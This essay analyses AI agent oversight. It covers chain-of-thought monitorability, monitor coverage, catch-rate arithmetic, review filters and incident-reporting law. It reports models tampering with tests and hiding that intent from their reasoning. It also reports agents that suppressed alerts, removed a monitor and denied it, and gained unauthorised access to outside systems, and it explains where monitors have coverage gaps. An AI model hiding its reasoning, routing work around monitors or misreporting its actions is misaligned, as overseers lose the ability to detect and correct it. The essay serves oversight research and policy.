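All of these monitors work much better when the agent's chain of thought reveals what it is doing. Developers can damage that source of evidence through training, sometimes without meaning to.

OpenAI demonstrated the danger in March 2025 in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. It was training a model on programming tasks that required passing a set of tests. The model sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests, and often said so plainly in its chain of thought. OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, as a monitor to catch the cheating, then tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor found evidence of it in the reasoning.

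The penalty reduced cheating somewhat, but the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating that remained, because the model had learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. The monitor in this part of the experiment read only that reasoning, so one that also read the model's actions might have caught more. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. If the raw reasoning is unsuitable for customers, a separate model can summarise it or clean it up.

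Avoiding direct penalties on reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward, one that reinforces something other than what the developer wanted, can also make reasoning less informative. Among other causes, it cites reasoning that accidentally leaks into the graded material. A model may also carry over habits from its answers, which earn rewards, to the reasoning that precedes them.

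For a time, the measurements were reassuring. In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint planted in a task had affected the model's answer. Others tested whether the monitor could identify the steps a model had taken, or predict a property of its output such as cheating. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Two large training runs did not materially reduce monitorability, though OpenAI cautioned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might reduce it.

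Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could read Astra's reasoning. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor would need. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned for longer. But in one set of health questions, planted information changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that information.

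Astra can also control its chain of thought much better. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months before, a study of 13 models from several developers found success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI found in tests that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, and outside testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describe.

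Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The AI publication Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning, including problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. There may be no chain of thought to read on such tasks.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. If so, a company can follow its own March 2025 advice and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control increased during training.

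OpenAI's main argument that Astra is safe to release is that it behaves better. When the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor is less likely to have missed conspicuous acts such as deleting data, which it can see in the agent's actions, than work that the agent deliberately did badly.

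OpenAI is also reassured that it found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. It infers that the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) casts some doubt on this inference. In its experiments, monitors failed to detect what had influenced the models, even though the models needed their chain of thought to reach the answer. Earlier experiments of this kind had found almost perfect monitoring, so the result may depend heavily on the task.

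The developer has to take responsibility here because only the developer controls training. Outsiders mostly have to trust its account of what it did. When METR assessed four companies, it relied partly on their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers publish measurements that would reveal a decline in monitorability. These would cover how easily people can follow a model's reasoning, how faithfully that reasoning reflects the model's computation, and how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses. Developers would also report how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than without it. If that difference fell towards zero, the chain of thought would no longer be helping the monitor much.

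They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw chain of thought and to details of the model's design, because otherwise nobody can check the published figures. Developers have reason to refuse, because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each disclosed some but not all of the proposed measurements.

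Davies and Bearman expect that publishing a decline will hurt a company's reputation. Yet OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew much criticism and released the model anyway. The company says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. OpenAI would be easier to hold to that promise if it published the limit before training the next model.

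### Privacy, access and deletion

Complete, unalterable transcripts are good evidence but a serious privacy risk. They may contain passwords, unpublished research, customers' documents or an employee's private remarks. Each new organisation that holds copies gives thieves another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

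OpenAI prioritizes confidentiality in its arrangement for customers. When its monitor flags a customer's agent, the customer can retrieve a category describing the concern, but not a transcript or a full investigation report. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, even the category may be missing. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep the records they need. Customers who ask the developer to retain no data should expect little help from it after an incident.

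Inside a company, access can widen with the seriousness of the alert. Most managers need only alert counts. A reviewer needs the flagged passage and enough of the session to understand it, and an investigator may need the whole session. The system should record who opened each transcript and why, since a manager could use employees' stored conversations with agents to spy on them. Outside reviewers can read sensitive records without taking copies away. The Straits Times reports that the METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring used company devices that never left the building.

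Deleting transcripts quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for about two months before the company found out, so a rule that deleted every transcript after 30 days would have erased the earliest ones. A company might keep ordinary transcripts for a year and those behind serious alerts for longer. It should set these periods in advance and stop deleting relevant records as soon as an investigation begins, so that the people with the most to lose from the investigation can't decide which records survive.

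Redaction can also remove evidence. If software deletes every password from a transcript, an investigator may not be able to tell that an agent used the same stolen password on two systems. Replacing each password with a consistent label, such as "credential A", keeps that information without revealing the password. The security team can keep the original transcript under stricter access controls in case the label isn't enough.

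Someone also has to check what the company has removed. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the public summary of the METR and Redwood review. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. It would be better if the company marked every omission and gave a general reason, such as "customer data" or "security weakness". An auditor with access to the original could then check whether the reason was true.

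## Measuring how much a monitor catches

Good records let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, but only after someone notices a reason to investigate. An outsider judging a company's monitoring mainly wants to know how likely it is that a person with the authority to respond would find out about a harmful act, and how soon, but no AI developer has published enough to answer that.

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, reached this conclusion in its 2026 study of offline monitoring. It knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. Both use planted tests. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags them, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, because employees may notice only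 the obvious cases.

The study recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model output that the monitor reads, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of planted tests that the monitoring system sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those tests that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make planted tests resemble the attacks a misaligned model might really carry out, because otherwise the results of the tests mean little.

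### The chance of catching one harmful act

Multiplying the first three numbers gives a rough catch rate:

**chance of catching one act = coverage × share of planted tests that reach a reviewer × share of those that reviewers escalate**

Suppose a monitor reads 85% of agent activity, 80% of planted tests reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of the tests they see. The chance of catching a harmful act is then 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.61. Out of 100 harmful acts, 15 happen in activity the monitor doesn't read, the monitor or its filters miss another 17, and reviewers wrongly dismiss about seven, leaving about 61 that reach someone who can act.

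A company can also use the separate figures to decide where to spend its effort. In this example, perfect reviewers would raise the catch rate to only 68%, while a monitor and filters that lost nothing would raise it to about 77%.

The formula works only if the testers plant their tests only in activity that the monitor covers. If they spread the tests across all activity, the results already include the coverage gaps, and multiplying by coverage would count those gaps twice. Pistillo and colleagues prefer to plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all agent activity and report the share that neither monitors nor people catch. This gives a single number that is hard to misread and that reflects problems staff notice without the monitor's help. However, testers can't plant a flaw in a system that nobody remembered to list, so the company still needs a separate count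 of its agents' activity.

Developers have tested their monitors far more than they have tested the people who review the alerts. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work, planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see what the built-in monitors of Claude Code and Codex would miss. Nobody has published a comparable test of human reviewers. Other industries do test people this way. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents are known only to the tester.

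Planted tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers also write tests only for the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. A catch rate of 61% applies to those kinds, and the rate for an unfamiliar kind could be much lower.

Running more tests also makes the estimate more precise. If 40 out of 50 planted tests reach a reviewer, the measured share is 80%, but the true share could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. With 400 out of 500, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%.

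A catch rate also needs a time limit. Without one, a company could count an act it discovered three months later as a success. A developer that wanted to stop agents during a training run might report the share of planted tests reviewers escalated within an hour. For recurring faults in office agents, a limit of a week might be short enough.

### Why ten attempts may be no easier to catch than one

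A monitor that catches 61% of single acts would catch at least one of an agent's ten attempts more than 99.9% of the time, if each attempt had the same chance of detection regardless of what happened to the others. The chance of missing all ten would be about 0.39 to the tenth power, or less than one in 10,000.

That calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose all ten attempts happen in the same type of activity, such as sessions that use one internal tool, and the monitor reads either all of those sessions or none of them. With 85% coverage, there is an 85% chance that it reads them, in which case it will almost certainly catch at least one attempt, and a 15% chance that it reads none and misses all ten. The chance of catching the agent is therefore about 85%, and it would be about the same after 100 attempts. An investigator who already knows that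 the monitor didn't read those sessions would put the chance at zero.

Even the 85% assumes that chance determines whether the monitor covers the agent's activity. The estimate would be even less accurate if the agent could move its work out of the monitor's view. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators test whether agents can route their own traffic around the monitor. CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system and found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not checked this.

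Misses can also cluster after the monitor has read a session. If the monitor doesn't recognise a certain kind of sabotage, it may miss that kind every time, and a reviewer who considers some shortcut normal will probably dismiss every alert about it. In the extreme case, the same cause decides the outcome of all ten attempts, and the chance of catching at least one is still only 61%.

Anthropic's contractor platforms show how large a cluster of misses can become. While the bioweapons classifiers were off, any number of dangerous requests could have passed without an alert. The company later had the model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during that period. The Next Web reports that it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic could measure what it had missed only because it still had the raw transcripts.

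### Eighty real alerts among 10,000 false ones

A company could catch every harmful act by flagging every transcript, but nobody could read them all. When harmful acts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose agents produce 10 million transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 80 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

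If those transcripts represent a week's work and each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the company needs about 2,520 hours of review, or 63 people working 40 hours each. All but 20 of those hours would go to false alarms. Reviewers would dismiss about 125 harmless transcripts for every harmful one, and after a few weeks they might tire and start dismissing the harmful ones too. The catch rate would then fall even though the monitor was working as well as before.

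A smaller team that reviewed 50 of these alerts each week, picked at random, would have only about a one in three chance of seeing any of the 80 real ones.

Companies therefore put more automated filters between the monitor and the reviewers. Suppose a second filter discards 99% of the false alerts and keeps 75% of the true ones. Reviewers receive 160 alerts, 60 of them real, and one person can read them all in a 40-hour week. But the filter has also discarded 20 real alerts, so only 60% of the harmful transcripts reach a person. A company that published only the monitor's 80% would overstate that share by a third, so GovAI's second disclosure counts the tests that reach human reviewers, not those the monitor flags.

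The invented numbers are close to real ones. Anthropic's monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. That is one or two in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, so the steps in between remove about 1,999 out of every 2,000. Almost all of those removed may be false alarms, but neither the public nor Anthropic can be sure without planting test transcripts and checking whether they reach a reviewer.

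OpenAI and Anthropic each send around 50 cases a week to people for review. OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of transcripts over five months, or at most a few million a week. Anthropic's weekly volume a few months later was more than ten times that. The companies may define a transcript differently, but the similar number of cases despite this difference in volume suggests that the size of the review team, more than the amount of misbehaviour, determines how many cases people see.

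A larger review team therefore helps only if the company loosens its filters at the same time. The company could find out whether that is worth the money by having people read a random sample of the alerts its filters discarded. If a sample of 500 contained no real cases, the filters would probably be sound. If it contained five, about 1,000 of every 100,000 discarded alerts might be real.

### OpenAI's two coverage figures

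OpenAI claimed 99.9% coverage for its internal coding traffic, while METR and Redwood Research later estimated 75% to 94% for agents on OpenAI's stronger models. The figures differ at least partly because they measure different things.

Cross (2026) reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* that the 75% to 94% range applies only to traffic through the Responses API, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Most coverage of the review left this out. For internal traffic from Codex, the researchers found that 99.2% was eligible for monitoring.

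The Codex figure is the better one to compare with OpenAI's 99.9%. The two are close, but the share of traffic the monitor can't reach is eight times as large in the Codex figure, at 0.8% compared with 0.1%. Across 10 million sessions, that would mean 80,000 unread sessions instead of 10,000.

Even this comparison is inexact. OpenAI's figure describes March, while *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the system as it stood on and before 21 July and does not assess changes OpenAI was making at the time. "Internal coding traffic" may also include more or less than Codex. Traffic is eligible for monitoring if the system is set up to read it, but some eligible sessions may go unread if the monitor crashes or falls behind, so actual coverage could be lower than either of the researchers' figures.

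The range from 75% to 94% is wide, and the researchers considered it substantially uncertain in both directions. It is still the more worrying result, because it concerns the strongest models and isn't limited to the standard coding agent. With the other two values from the earlier example, 99.9% coverage gives a catch rate of 72%, while coverage of 75% to 94% gives a catch rate of 54% to 68%. If an agent did all its work in uncovered traffic, the rate would again be zero.

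Anthropic has published less about its coverage. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found during a pilot assessment that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed calls to subagents entirely. Missing those calls is a serious gap because an agent can hand the harmful part of a job to a subagent. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, which could mean anything from just over half of them to nearly all.

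A coverage figure is useful only if the company also states which agents and models it includes, the date, and how the company counted the total. The company should also say whether the monitor read the activity or was only set up to read it.

### Why a quiet monitor proves little

OpenAI's monitor had two other reassuring results in March. Its findings matched employees' reports, and it found no real session at the highest severity level. A monitor that misses a great deal could still produce both results.

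Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 harmful sessions. In 20 of them the harm is obvious, such as a deleted folder. In the other 80 it is subtle, such as an experiment that the agent deliberately ran badly. Employees report 10 of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 20 obvious sessions and 20 of the subtle ones. Measured against the employee reports, it scores 100%, even though it missed 60 of the 100 harmful sessions.

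A perfect score on a small number of reports would be weak evidence even if employees noticed subtle and obvious harm equally well. A monitor that catches only 74% of harmful sessions has about a one in 20 chance of catching ten out of ten. Companies should therefore say how many reports they compared. The comparison is still worth making, because employees report things agents really did, while testers have to invent their cases. It would be alarming if a monitor failed to flag something an employee had spotted unaided.

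The absence of severe alerts is some evidence that no severe act occurred, but less than it seems. With a catch rate of 61%, a single severe act has a 39% chance of producing no escalated alert. An outsider who thought there was a 10% chance that one such act had happened in a given period should lower that estimate to about 4% after learning that no alert was escalated. If the outsider expected the act to happen in activity that the monitor doesn't cover, the absence of alerts should not change the estimate.

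The count also depends on how the monitor grades what it finds. When OpenAI's agents suppressed alerts and removed a monitor in October, neither case was rated high enough to page the security team. A company that reported only its top-level alerts for that week could have reported none. A company could make such counts meaningful by including severe cases in its planted tests and publishing the share of them that the monitor grades as severe.

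In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Rep. Casar's office notes that the company had started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. The models had been running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, so the lack of alerts was not evidence of how the models had behaved.

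Anthropic's later search for other incidents also had a coverage gap. To work quickly, the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The earliest known incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, up from about three for the earliest one known before. Someone who read in July that Anthropic had searched 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents might reasonably have thought the list was complete.

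### A one-page disclosure

Each quarter, companies could publish a single page with the numbers an outsider needs. Percentages for broad types of activity would do little to help a model avoid detection. A list of the exact systems that the monitor can't read would help much more, so only the people who check the monitoring should receive it.

The page below is for an invented company whose agents ran 10 million sessions in one quarter. The company could truthfully advertise 93% coverage, because most of its sessions are run by coding agents, but its estimated catch rate for office agents is only 25%, so each type of activity has its own row. The testers planted all their tests in activity that the monitor covers.

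**Monitoring of internal agents, third quarter (invented figures)**

| Type of activity | Sessions | Share the monitor read | Planted tests | Reached a reviewer | Escalated within a week | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000,000 | 99% | 200 | 168 | 151 | 75% |
| Research and model training | 1,500,000 | 80% | 200 | 150 | 132 | 53% |
| Office work and other uses | 500,000 | 40% | 100 | 70 | 63 | 25% |

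| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the company count sessions? | From the usage records of the servers that run the models, not from the monitor's own log |
| How long did it take to escalate planted tests? | Half took less than six hours; one in ten took more than four days |
| Who wrote the tests, and from what? | A team outside the monitoring group adapted real transcripts; reviewers did not know when tests would arrive |
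| How well did the monitor grade severity? | It graded 41 of the 60 most serious planted tests as severe |
| How many real alerts were there? | The monitor raised 9,300; filters passed 600 to reviewers, who confirmed 45, including two severe cases |
| What did the filters discard by mistake? | Staff read a random sample of 500 discarded alerts and found one real case |
| Did employees find anything the monitor missed? | They reported 14 sessions; the monitor had flagged 12 |
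| What changed this quarter? | A new version of the monitor replaced the old one on 3 August; 100 of the planted tests came before that date |
| Where are the known gaps? | Agents from other suppliers and some local experiments; the outside checker has the full list |
| Who checked these figures? | A named outside evaluator recounted the sessions and wrote 50 of the 500 planted tests |
| What has the company left out? | Two details, both marked "security weakness"; the outside evaluator has seen them |

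## Deciding which alerts become incident reports

Quarterly figures can help an outsider judge a company's monitoring, but a website owner won't learn from them that an agent recently broke in. In the invented company's quarter, reviewers confirmed 45 alerts, two of them severe. Someone at the company has to decide which of the 45 it must report by law and which others it should disclose anyway.

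### From alert to report

Suppose that in the file-upload case the firewall had let the connection through and the folder also held customers' addresses. The reviewer confirms the alert by checking the transcript against the firewall's log, which the agent couldn't edit. She also notes when the monitor raised the alert, when she opened it and when she became sure, because legal deadlines can depend on any of these times.

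The company then preserves the evidence, including the transcript and the agent's instructions and permissions at the time. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep records of the company's decisions, such as who approved the agent's access and what risks they accepted, because those decisions may have contributed to the incident.

Laws offer little guidance on which records to keep. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but its section on incident reports has no such rule for transcripts (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

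The next step is to judge severity. A person should start from the monitor's grade and consider both the harm that happened and the harm that could easily have happened. Companies have no standard severity scale, so one company's "high" may be another's "moderate". A company's scale may also measure something quite different from the legal definitions. OpenAI's system did not grade either of the October cases in which agents disabled monitoring as urgent, yet those cases come closer to California's definition than many break-ins would. Whoever applies the legal definitions should therefore see every confirmed alert, not only those graded severe.

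The company also has to identify who was affected. The transcript shows which addresses the agent contacted, but the company must still find out who owns them and whose information was in the files. Many of these people will never have used the company's products. The European Commission's draft reporting template concentrates on harm to users, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while the OECD's framework covers groups such as children, trade unions and businesses. The owner of a website that an agent enters may also not know whom to ask. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from.

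One alert can require a company to notify a customer under a contract, a privacy regulator under data breach law, and an authority that handles AI incidents. It makes sense to warn the affected party first, because that party can still limit the damage. The company can send a three-sentence warning with the time, the system and the agent's address before it understands the cause.

The first report will often be incomplete or wrong, so somebody has to correct it. The Commission's template allows for this by limiting the first report to basic questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaving the root cause to a final report. California and New York let a developer amend its report but don't require it to, so a report that gives the cause as "unknown" could remain the authority's only account of the incident.

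### What must be reported, to whom and how fast

SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A business that only rents such a model has no reporting duty under either law.

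The European Union has two channels for reporting AI incidents. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems report to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report to the EU AI Office. High-risk systems include some systems used in hiring or critical infrastructure. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet their reporting duty, including the deadlines.

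| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | Providers and deployers | Providers of systemic-risk models that have signed the code |
| What they report | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms as the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights |
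| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities | EU AI Office |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident happened | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
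| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered | Seldom: most internal agents are not high-risk systems | Unclear for models not yet on the market |
| Near misses | Only some deception | Only some deception | Not covered | Not covered in general |
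| Deception of the developer without outside harm | Covered if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The same | Not covered | Not covered by itself |

The two American laws set a high threshold for harm. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes falls in a company's share value from the $1 billion.

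Unlike the other clauses, the one on deception applies even when nobody outside the company has been harmed. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had no such clause and tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026), so a company can't gain time there by delaying its formal conclusion.

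But neither law specifies whether a company has learned something when only its monitor has flagged it. Anthropic's staff almost always review a transcript within a week, so if an unread alert counts as the company's knowledge, New York's deadline could pass before anyone opens it. If it doesn't count, a company that reads its alerts slowly gets more time to report. A regulator could resolve this by starting the reporting period a fixed time after the alert, such as two days for alerts the monitor grades as severe.

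The authorities also may not know whether a report is late, because neither state requires its reporting form to include the date of discovery, although each authority could add it. Both states' forms must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The Commission's template has separate fields for when an incident began, when it ended and when someone detected it, though Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end" could mean when the system was repaired or when the harm stopped.

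California and New York also require large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In California, these summaries and the incident reports go to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The summaries might reveal a pattern of near misses, but a company can write one without mentioning any particular alert.

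### Three alerts under each definition

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the kinds of alert that monitors raise. The answers below assume that nobody died or was injured.

| Alert | California and New York | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent works around a restriction, with no effect outside the company | Only if it deceived the developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No |
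| An agent uploads company files to a public site | No, unless the same deception clause applies | Possibly, if the agent is part of a high-risk system and the files hold personal data | Yes if the files include model weights; otherwise it depends on how serious the breach is |
| An agent opens non-public files on a government site | No, unless the deception clause applies or the damage is catastrophic | Possibly, if the agent is part of a high-risk system and the files hold personal data | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

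Most workarounds fall outside all four sets of rules. An agent that gets an "Access is denied" message and openly tries another route hasn't deceived anyone. OpenAI's two cases from October 2026 are harder to classify, because one agent didn't mention in its report to the researcher that it had suppressed alerts, and the other denied removing a monitor. Both agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour wouldn't apply.

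OpenAI could still give two reasons not to report them. It doesn't know whether the agents misunderstood their instructions, and an agent that misunderstands isn't obviously using "deceptive techniques". The tasks were also harmless. But an agent that removes a monitor during a harmless task might do the same during a dangerous one, and that general tendency increases the risk. I expect lawyers would sometimes disagree about such cases, and the developer decides first.

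If the October cases qualify, California's deadlines fall on 18 and 21 October, since OpenAI detected each case on the day it happened. The public may never find out whether the company filed reports, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The laws differ most on stolen model weights. If an agent copied a frontier model's weights to a public website, the EU code would give the developer five days to report it. In California and New York, the clause on weights applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the developer would have to report the theft only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the deception clause describes.

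How these rules treat other kinds of company files depends mainly on what the files contain. AI incident laws probably do not apply if the files hold only the company's own plans, because the company has harmed only itself. If they hold customers' addresses, privacy law may require notice regardless of what the AI laws require.

California's definition can cover a hidden attempt to disable a company's own monitor, even if it harms nobody, yet miss the break-in at the government site. The state's definition of catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack, but only if it meets the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. In Europe, the break-in might be reportable, but the attempt on the monitor would not be.

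None of these rules gives the agency a right to receive reports from the developer. Reports go to an emergency office, a financial regulator, a national authority or the AI Office, and the agency would receive them only if that body passed them on. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. California's may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Neither state's rules name foreign governments as possible recipients.

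### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The government therefore heard about the access ten to fourteen weeks after it happened. Part of that delay came from a failure to detect the access sooner, which better monitoring could shorten. The rest came from a failure to notify the government promptly, as OpenAI held the information for 10 to 40 days, depending on which day in August it found out. A 72-hour deadline would have expired in every case, and California's 15-day deadline would have expired unless OpenAI found out on or after 26 August.

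Probably neither deadline would have applied. New York's law was not yet in force, and access to a portal would meet California's definition only if it involved catastrophic harm or the kind of deception it covers. Australia had no equivalent law. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had made AI-specific incident reporting mandatory.

While OpenAI knew and the government didn't, the people who run the portal had no particular reason to check whether others could use the same weakness, or to save logs from June before routine deletion removed them. An investigation needs both OpenAI's record of what its agent did and the server logs, which only the Australian side could examine. The server logs get harder to recover with each week of delay.

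A separate duty to warn the owner of an affected system would fill this gap. It could have a short deadline, perhaps 72 hours after a person confirms that an agent entered the system without permission, and it would apply regardless of how much damage the agent did. Developers would sometimes send mistaken warnings, but spending a few hours checking one is a small burden compared with not knowing about a real intrusion for a month.

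### What public databases collect

If a company reports an incident only to a regulator, researchers and other companies learn little from it. Both groups rely mostly on public databases, which define incidents more broadly than the laws do. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, whether the harm is to people, property or the environment. The OECD's monitor defines incidents by actual harm, much as the EU does, but it also tracks hazards, or potential dangers. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that might cause harm, but only once they have become public.

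Together these databases contain thousands of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues observe that, because the databases rely on news reports, they favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow or widely spread harms that seldom make headlines. The AI Incident Database tries to widen its coverage with a leaderboard that credits people for submitting reports.

Alerts from company monitors rarely become public incident reports, because blocked attempts seldom make the news and companies have reasons to keep transcripts private. The new laws will change this only slightly. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish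 them.

This affects what researchers can conclude from the databases. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. An agent that a monitor stopped within minutes would seldom have caused a recorded harm, so the share of dangerous behaviour that companies stop could be much higher than 20%. Researchers could find out only from the companies' own records.

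### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

Even complete records would be easy to misread. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three reasons an incident count can rise: people report a larger share of incidents, people use AI more, or each use of AI becomes more likely to cause harm. Only the third means that the systems have become more dangerous.

Agents can seem to be getting safer because the rate of reported incidents falls, even while the true rate rises. Suppose developers report 20 unauthorised entries into outside systems one year and 40 the next, while their agents' sessions with internet access grow from 10 million to 40 million. Reported entries fall from two per million sessions to one. But if developers report half of all entries in the first year and only a fifth in the second, the true numbers are 40 and 200, and the true rate rises from four per million sessions to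 five.

To avoid such mistakes, Mengesha and colleagues start with a narrow question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate trends in exposure and harm separately. They call a problem "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are growing, "mitigating" if exposure is growing while harm per use falls, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. Where the evidence can't support even a rough estimate, they decline to classify the problem, which stops anyone from treating missing data as good news.

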